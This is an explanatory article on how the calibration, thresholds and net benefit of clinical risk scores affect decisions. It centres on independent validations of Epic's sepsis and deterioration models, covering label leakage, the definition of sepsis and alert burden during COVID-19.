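# Acting on machine probability estimates in life-or-death decisions

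## Calibration, and why decisions about scarce care depend on it

A risk score is a numerical estimate, computed from a patient's data, of the chance of an outcome such as sepsis or death. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, adding up points for age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Newer ones use machine-learning models that draw on the whole electronic health record. Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need urgent attention, transplant services who gets the next organ, insurers how long to pay for nursing care, and emergency services which call to respond to first. A model's target is the outcome its builders train it to predict.

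A score's discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients who get a score of 20% will have the outcome.

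Eight invented patients, two of whom die, show how far apart these can lie.

| Patient | Outcome | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 80% | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | died | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| 3 | survived | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | survived | 15% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 5 | survived | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 6 | survived | 5% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 7 | survived | 5% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 8 | survived | 5% | 0.5% | 25% |
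| Average | 25% died | 25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scores A and B both rank the patients perfectly. Two deaths and six survivors make twelve pairs, and in every pair both scores are higher for the patient who died. But score B is score A divided by ten, so a doctor who believed it would expect one death among forty such patients when ten will die. Score C is right on average but useless for telling patients apart. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the same division by ten in a prostate cancer example. The AUROC does not change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

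*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an external validation (a test on patients whose data were not used to build the model) of two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. A version of the older Framingham score had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overstated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, while those using the Framingham version would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the Framingham version and so selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

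### Measuring calibration and repairing it

The crudest check compares a score's average with the share of patients who die. If a score averages 12% over a ward's patients and 8% of them die, it is four percentage points too high on average. Score C passes this check, so other checks are needed too.

The calibration slope catches errors that cancel out in the average. It works with odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. An analyst takes past patients with their outcomes and fits the equation

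log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score.

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means the score is too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, usually because the model has fitted noise in its training data (overfitting). With b = 0.5 and a = 0, the correct odds are the square root of the stated odds, so a stated 90% (odds of 9) should be 75% (odds of 3), and a stated 10% should be 25%. A slope above 1 means the score is too close to the average. With b fixed at 1, the intercept a measures the average error on the same scale, and a negative value means the score overstates risk.

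A score can look well calibrated on these two numbers and still be off in the middle of the range. A calibration plot would show this. It puts stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of events on the vertical axis, so a calibrated score follows the diagonal. The plot needs a lot of data. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. For an outcome that affects 2% of patients, that means about 10,000 records.

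The same paper distinguishes agreement with the diagonal from a stricter standard, under which the stated risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics, and calls the stricter standard utopian. That is fair as statistics, but a model that meets only the looser standard can still misstate the risk for whole groups. Suppose 100 patients score 20% and 20 of them die. If 5 of the deaths are among 50 patients from one group and 15 are among 50 from another, the true risks were 10% and 30%, yet the plot for all 100 still looks perfect. This group miscalibration can follow race, as it did with an organ-failure score in plans for rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

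Recalibration adjusts a model's stated risks using data from local patients. The simplest version changes only the intercept, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. A fuller version also changes the slope. Neither changes how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same. If the local sample is large enough, analysts can re-estimate the weight of every predictor. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an AUROC of 0.69, an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Taken alone, that intercept cuts the odds by about two thirds, so a stated risk of 50% should have been 26%. Re-estimating the weights improved the calibration.

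A well-calibrated score can also lose its calibration. Van Calster and colleagues list the usual reasons: a model from a hospital where a disease is common tends to overstate risk where it is rare, referral patterns and treatments change over the years, and laboratories differ in how they measure the same substance. In heart surgery, the maintainers of the American STS risk models re-estimate them periodically, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review. Such checks are rarer for machine-learning tools already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which examines a tool running in the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, cites only a few earlier studies of models after deployment.

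### The threshold for acting

A wrong probability does harm when somebody acts on it, and many clinical actions have a threshold, a score above which the doctor treats or the alarm sounds. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives the standard account of where to set the threshold, and also covers the choice between treating at once and testing first. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the short derivation.

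Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Treating a patient who has it brings a gain B, compared with leaving that patient alone. Treating a patient who does not have it brings a cost C, such as side effects or a needless operation. The expected gain from treating is then

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive exactly when

p > C / (B + C).

With C = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who recommends a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer. This doctor considers a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy and would do no more than ten biopsies to find one cancer.

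If 100 patients have a true risk of 15% but their charts show 5%, the doctor sees a number below 10% and treats none of them, although 15 need treatment. Treating all 100 would have gained 15 × 9 = 135 and lost 85, for a net gain of 50. Based on the charts, the doctor expected treatment to gain 5 × 9 = 45 and lose 95, for a net loss of 50. The doctor followed a sound rule, so the harm came entirely from the wrong estimate. The same ten-point error higher up the scale would not have changed the decision, since the doctor would treat a patient at 60% even if the chart showed 50%.

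### Net benefit

Adding up the same gains and costs over all patients gives a grade for the whole score. Call the treated patients who needed treatment true positives (TP) and the treated patients who did not false positives (FP). The total gain is B × TP − C × FP. Dividing by B and by the number of patients N gives

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × C/B.

The ratio C/B equals the odds at the threshold, which are 1 to 9 when the threshold is 10%. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 sick patients in every 100 without treating anybody needlessly. A score has to have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero.

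This example uses 1,000 hypothetical patients and a risk threshold of 10%. Of these patients, 500 have a true risk of 2%, 300 have a risk of 15% and 200 have a risk of 40%, so 135 will have the event.

| Policy | Treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on correct probabilities | 500 | 125 | 375 | 0.083 |
| Act on probabilities divided by 3 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.067 |
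| Act on probabilities divided by 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 135 | 865 | 0.039 |

With correct probabilities, the score flags 500 patients, including 125 of the 135 who will have the event. Its sensitivity is therefore 93% and its positive predictive value is 25%. Dividing the probabilities by three lowers the middle group's estimate to 5%, below the threshold, and the resulting loss is equivalent to about 17 true positives per thousand patients. Dividing them by five lowers the sickest group's estimate to 8%, so nobody gets treatment, and the hospital would do better to discard the score and treat everyone. The AUROC is identical in the first three rows.

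*Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) found the same pattern in simulations with 500,000 patients in each setting. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. It could make a score worse than the no-score policies in two situations: when the score understated risk and the threshold was below the overall event rate, as in the table, or when the score overstated risk and the threshold was above that rate. Better discrimination reduced the loss. Scores that stayed too close to the average also lost net benefit, but never did worse than the no-score policies.

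The paper also examines a real case. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation brings no benefit if the tissue is benign. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue had an AUROC of 0.85 in Norway and 0.77 on 315 patients in Indiana, where its calibration slope was 0.53. Using the model was worse than one of the no-score policies at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it was no longer worse at any threshold.

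Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved in general that a score that follows the diagonal of the calibration plot never has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. This holds for the population as a whole, but the score can still do worse than those alternatives for a miscalibrated group within it. Good discrimination gives no such guarantee. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) compares two prostate cancer models. The one called Sunnybrook had the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but it understated risk at the lower end, and Van Calster and Vickers report that it was harmful, as measured by net benefit, over a range of thresholds there.

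### One rescuer and two people

Some choices involve no threshold. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), two cars plunge into water and a robot has to choose whom to save. It calculates that the detective Del Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and a girl named Sarah has an 11% chance, and it saves Spooner. The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?* (2016) gives the same figures.

If the two figures are chances of survival with rescue, the robot gives Spooner 45% and Sarah 11%. A method that halved everybody's chances would give 22.5% and 5.5%, and the robot would still pick Spooner. It could therefore be badly miscalibrated and make the same choice as a perfect forecaster. An error in only one person's estimate can change who should be saved. If the method was based on data from adults and understates a child's chances fivefold, Sarah's true chance is 55%, and the robot has saved the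 wrong person by its own standard. Since 45 is about 4.1 times 11, a one-sided error has to exceed that factor before the choice changes.

A deeper problem, which better calibration would not fix, is that neither number measures how much a rescue would improve a person's chance of survival. Suppose Spooner has a 40% chance of getting out alone and Sarah has 1%. Rescue then raises his chance by 5 points, to 45%, and hers by 10, to 11%. The expected number of survivors is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46 if the robot tries to save Spooner, and 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51 if it tries to save Sarah. Maximizing expected survivors therefore favors Sarah, even though both original figures were correct.

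Choosing by gain is also more sensitive to error. On the original figures, the robot's estimate for Sarah would have to be wrong by more than 34 points to change the decision. With gains of 5 and 10 points, an error of six points in any one of the four estimates can change it.

In the film, Spooner accepts that he was the logical choice, but his complaint is that a child's 11% chance was enough to justify saving her instead. That means counting her survival as worth more than 4.1 times his, a value judgement that no data on drowning would settle. Once the calculation includes the chances of surviving without rescue, she should be rescued first even if both lives are weighted equally.

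### Ranking, probability and benefit

Different decisions therefore require different kinds of accuracy from a score. A team with ten free beds that admits the ten highest-scoring patients needs only a correct ranking, so an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change who is admitted. A team that acts above a fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. A service that wants to save as many people as possible with a scarce treatment needs an estimate of treatment benefit, which is a patient's chance of a good outcome with treatment minus the chance without it.

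Prognosis can sometimes be used to estimate benefit. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a one-point risk of the side effect, so 10% is the threshold for treatment. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a general formula for cases where treatment prevents the predicted event, in which the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk. The formula assumes that treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Under that assumption, a patient at 40% risk gains four times as much as a patient at 10%, and ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit.

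The assumption can fail for the sickest patients. Someone with a 95% chance of dying, treated or not, would top a list ranked by risk but gain nothing from being treated. Ranking by survival after treatment has the opposite fault, since it favours people like Spooner, who might well have lived without treatment.

Benefit is also much harder to check than prognosis. Each patient's record shows what happened under the care they received, but not what would have happened under the alternative, so researchers have to estimate benefit by comparing groups of patients, ideally in randomised trials. The recorded outcome may depend on an earlier forecast, as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect to die.

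### What researchers report

The evidence published with models is mostly about how well they rank patients. Two systematic reviews from June 2026 counted what else researchers had reported for models that predict outcomes in sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) covered 75 studies of machine-learning models, most of which predicted death. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) covered 84 studies with 235 models, including some conventional statistical ones.

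About half the studies assessed calibration (38 of the 75 and 46 of the 84), and even these counts are generous. Mazza and colleagues included studies that only briefly mentioned it. Of the 46 in the other review, 12 relied on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into bins and produces a p-value that doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues advise against using the test.

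External validation was rarer, done in 27 of the 75 studies and 18 of the 84. It matters even for measuring how well a model ranks patients by risk. One model for patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure had an AUROC of 0.812 on the records used to train it and 0.714 on a second database. Another, for sepsis with liver injury, reached 0.880 on one outside database and 0.697 on another. Much of this literature also rests on the same patients. 69 of the 75 studies and 36 of the 84 used MIMIC, a public collection of American intensive-care records, so the two reviews are far from independent samples of the field.

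Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of their 75 studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of weaknesses in the statistical analysis. Only three of the 75 included a prospective evaluation. Lei and colleagues found that 26 of their 84 studies had calculated net benefit across a range of thresholds. They calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.794 for the externally validated models, though results varied widely between studies. They could not pool calibration results because the studies had reported them too poorly and in too many different ways.

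## The Epic Sepsis Model in US hospitals

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, which is organ failure set off by an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and delay seems to increase the risk of death. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If the delay itself causes the increase, and 100 of every 1,000 patients treated at once would die, then a three-hour delay would raise the number of deaths to about 112. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because patients treated late differ in other ways from those treated early.

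Early sepsis is hard to recognize because no single test confirms it, and a fever or a racing heart has many other causes. US hospitals also have an administrative reason to look for it, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the company's Epic Sepsis Model, which checks patients' records around the clock.

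### How Epic built the first version

Epic developed version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of sepsis. During fitting, a penalty on large weights limits overfitting. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. In most published tests, the software produced a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

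The score looks like a percentage. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, describe it as the estimated probability of developing sepsis. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, who explains it as the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold rule, acting at a 6% risk makes sense if missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm (94 divided by 6).

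The model's weak point was what Epic trained it to predict. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, but hospitals and departments bill differently, so a billing code is an unreliable sign that a patient had the disease. Epic also defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. According to the University of Michigan's account, Singh objected that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, when they recognize it. Warnings are most useful in the cases clinicians miss. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

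### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published an external validation from Michigan's hospital in 2021. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, and sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%. The other 1,709 sepsis cases never triggered an alert. The team also judged the model's calibration poor, based on calibration plots.

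Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic as saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients. Epic also said that they had skipped the tuning hospitals do before turning the model on, and that the model would probably have found those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

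The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, since a higher one would have produced fewer of them. But the model caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and it would have caught even fewer at a higher threshold. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients might have benefited from an alert, though the study could not show whether one would have changed their treatment.

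Epic's statement did not dispute the definition of sepsis, but Singh raised the issue. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Bennett and colleagues tested the model on terms close to Epic's, counting any hospitalization with a diagnosis code for sepsis. Among 8,206 hospitalizations in Colorado, the AUROC was 0.73, and at a threshold of 5 the sensitivity was 66% and the positive predictive value 44%. These results are much better than those in Michigan, but 18% of the Colorado hospitalizations had a sepsis code. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis would get a positive predictive value of only about 21%.

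The definition of sepsis affects how well the model scores. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The AUROC of the second version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. That spread of 0.09 is large, but it is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's and Michigan's figures. Timing can make a bigger difference than the definition.

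### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Suppose a patient arrives with a score of 3. A doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Once the antibiotics enter the record, the score rises to 9. Two hours later, the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before that point will record a correct prediction two hours ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. Machine-learning researchers use the term "label leakage" when information about the answer gets into a model's inputs in this way.

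Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from this source in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They used the same definition of sepsis throughout and took each hospitalization's highest score before a cut-off time, varying only the cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen).

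| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model could therefore look excellent or useless at the same hospital and with the same definition. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the four items before the patient met the criteria. A rule that flagged every patient with such an order would have far exceeded the model's 38% sensitivity, but it would have raised an unknown number of false alarms and given doctors no new information.

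Besides leakage, the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 could also reflect how little data is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, excluding anything a clinician had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is a rough measure of how much harder early prediction is, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model.

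The method probably also contributed to the low AUROC of 0.47. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria five hours after admission, while the median patient without it stayed for 86 hours. A maximum score taken over several days is more likely to be high than one taken over a few hours, so the longer stays of patients without sepsis lower the AUROC. The comparison model had the same disadvantage, so the difference between the two models is better evidence of leakage than Epic's AUROC being below 0.5.

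Results from elsewhere fit this account. In Colorado the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston, where alerts appeared at a score of 6. Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert, with a median warning time of zero minutes, and in half of those patients the alert came after sepsis had begun.

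The Houston data also allow a rough check of the score's accuracy. A score of 6 or more should mean at least a 6% risk of sepsis over the next six hours, and sepsis followed 7.6% of the alerts within that time. The score may have been close to accurate for these patients, although some will have scored well above 6. Even an accurate probability is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

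### COVID-19 and the patient mix

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the surge extended beyond the university. They compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6. Because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

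The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because there were fewer patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining patients would come to 14%. The rest of the rise must come from higher scores among the patients in hospital, many of whom were severely ill with a new disease.

Statisticians call such a change in the patients dataset shift. It is unknown whether the shift worsened the model's calibration here, because the study counted alerts and did not measure accuracy. Sicker patients may have warranted higher scores. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. The AUROC measures this ranking, so it does not show how many patients score above the threshold. Nurses had to deal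 with that number, and even correct alerts can be too many for the staff on duty. Hospitals had also designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may be wrong for a viral disease.

Patient mix varies between hospitals in ordinary years as well. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network. Version 1 of the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

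### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before. Epic replaced the billing-code target with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records. Medications are still among the inputs. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

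*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The encounters took place at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, six hospitals of Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients. All four sites had retrained the model on local data. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at each site that gave a sensitivity of 60%. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

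| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value there | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
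| Median warning before clinicians' recognition | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity was 7% to 14%. Some of the improvement may come from version 2's local retraining.

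The timing problem has shrunk. When Wong and colleagues discarded all scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop in Boston, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they discarded scores after the first lactate order. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far above version 1's 0.47, though the two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different signs that clinicians suspected it.

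Excluding some first-hour cases raises the model's measured sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores are too erratic. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, because these patients had no usable score. From the hospital's point of view, the model did not catch these cases, and counting them as missed gives a sensitivity of 42% at Michigan.

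The warning times also have limits, because they cover only the cases the model caught and are measured against criteria that can lag behind good practice. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning two or four hours before the criteria are met would come after that point.

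The definition of sepsis is also partly circular. Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, counts an infection as suspected when a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one, and the alert then counts as correct. The definition misses patients whose sepsis nobody treats. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since the alerts were live. They note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2 and that staff had already been getting alerts from version 1. The Boston test supports their argument, because clinicians there never saw the scores and the AUROC was still 0.89 on the same definition.

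Most alerts remain false. The positive predictive values in the table count each patient once, at the first alert, and include sepsis that develops at any point in the stay. Ward staff, however, see repeated scores. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and calculated that a hospital would have to assess or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

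Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that counting each patient once overstates the model's performance. They tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, for each hour of the stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

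The difference arises partly because half the patients without sepsis went home within 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In Kamran's study of admitted patients, long stays had the opposite effect. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later correct alert.

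None of these studies measured whether version 2 saves lives, a question that researchers have put to some other sepsis alerts in trials.

### Moving a threshold between hospitals

The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer of its cases, while Emory would have caught more with Michigan's but had more false alarms. Epic recommends starting an evaluation at 25, according to Tuttle and colleagues. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues found the best balance between sensitivity and false alarms at 9, where the model caught 82% of cases and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. The right threshold therefore depends on the hospital. This is unsurprising when every site has retrained the model, because a score of 30 then comes from a different set of decision trees at each site.

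Hospitals with different patients can need different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases even when their scores are perfectly calibrated, so the range from 14 to 37 doesn't prove bad calibration. Suppose one hospital has 100 patients at 40% risk and 200 at 10%. It will see 40 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, so a threshold of 40 catches two thirds of them. A second hospital has 25 patients at 40% risk and 400 at 10%, which makes 10 cases and 40 cases. A threshold of 40 catches only a fifth of these, and the hospital has to lower it to 10 to reach 60%.

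The positive predictive values are more informative. If the score were the percent chance of sepsis later in the stay, at least 37% of the Emory patients who reached the threshold of 37 should have developed sepsis, but 25% did. At MetroHealth, the threshold was 35 and 20% developed it. The gap was smaller in Oregon (threshold 29, 26% developed sepsis) and Michigan (threshold 14, 13%). Some of the shortfall may be chance, because an alert fires when a fluctuating score first crosses the threshold, and some crossings are brief peaks. Still, reading these scores as percentages would be a mistake. Descriptions of version 1 had presented the score as a probability, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and Tuttle and colleagues write that the score is not an absolute probability.

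Wong and colleagues put a calibration plot for each of the four sites in a supplement, but the article itself gives no slope, intercept or other measure of calibration. Dutta and colleagues divided patients into ten groups by score, treated the score as a probability, and averaged the gap between predicted and observed risk. The average gap was 5 percentage points for Sepsis-3, and 6 and 7 points for the other two definitions of sepsis.

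Those errors are large relative to the share of patients who had sepsis, which was only 2.9% under the Sepsis-3 definition. A forecast of zero for everybody would have been off by just 2.9 points on average, a better result on this measure, even though it would have identified no cases. Only 2.0% and 1.2% of patients met the other two definitions, so errors of 6 and 7 points were possible only if the scores were too high on average.

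A hospital that wants a probability from the score has to recalibrate it on its own records, and repeat this when its mix of patients changes. In the spring of 2020, the mix changed in about three weeks.

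## The Epic Deterioration Index and other ward alerts, tested on patient deaths

Sepsis is one of many reasons a patient on an ordinary ward can suddenly get worse. A deterioration score covers all of them with one number, the estimated chance that the patient will soon die, move to intensive care or need the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside in an emergency. Researchers have counted deaths as well as measured accuracy for several deterioration alerts and some sepsis alerts.

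The outcomes that a deterioration score predicts include both events in the patient's body and decisions by the staff. A transfer to intensive care, for example, requires a doctor's order and a free bed. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hospital might transfer White patients sooner than equally ill American Indian patients. A score that correctly rated how ill both groups were would then look inaccurate for at least one of them.

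### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic released its Deterioration Index in 2017, after fitting it to more than 130,000 hospitalizations at three health care organizations. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a new score from 0 to 100 using the patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. A single equation predicts both escalation of care within 12 hours and death within 38 hours. It uses only the latest value of each input, so one new reading can change the score substantially.

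The index spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) reported that hundreds of hospitals were using it and quoted a doctor who said it was helping to save lives. The same month, KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* summarized reporting by the news site STAT that dozens of hospitals were applying it to COVID-19 patients while many were still struggling to validate it. By Epic's count, 21 organizations used it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. Nobody had yet published a peer-reviewed test of the index on any patients, and hospitals were using very different thresholds.

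Karandeep Singh, the Michigan physician who had criticized the sepsis model, led the first independent test. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) covered 392 hospitalizations for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. Clinicians could not see the scores. In 103 cases (26%), the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUROC of 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of the patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, usually about a day later. It flagged only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated.

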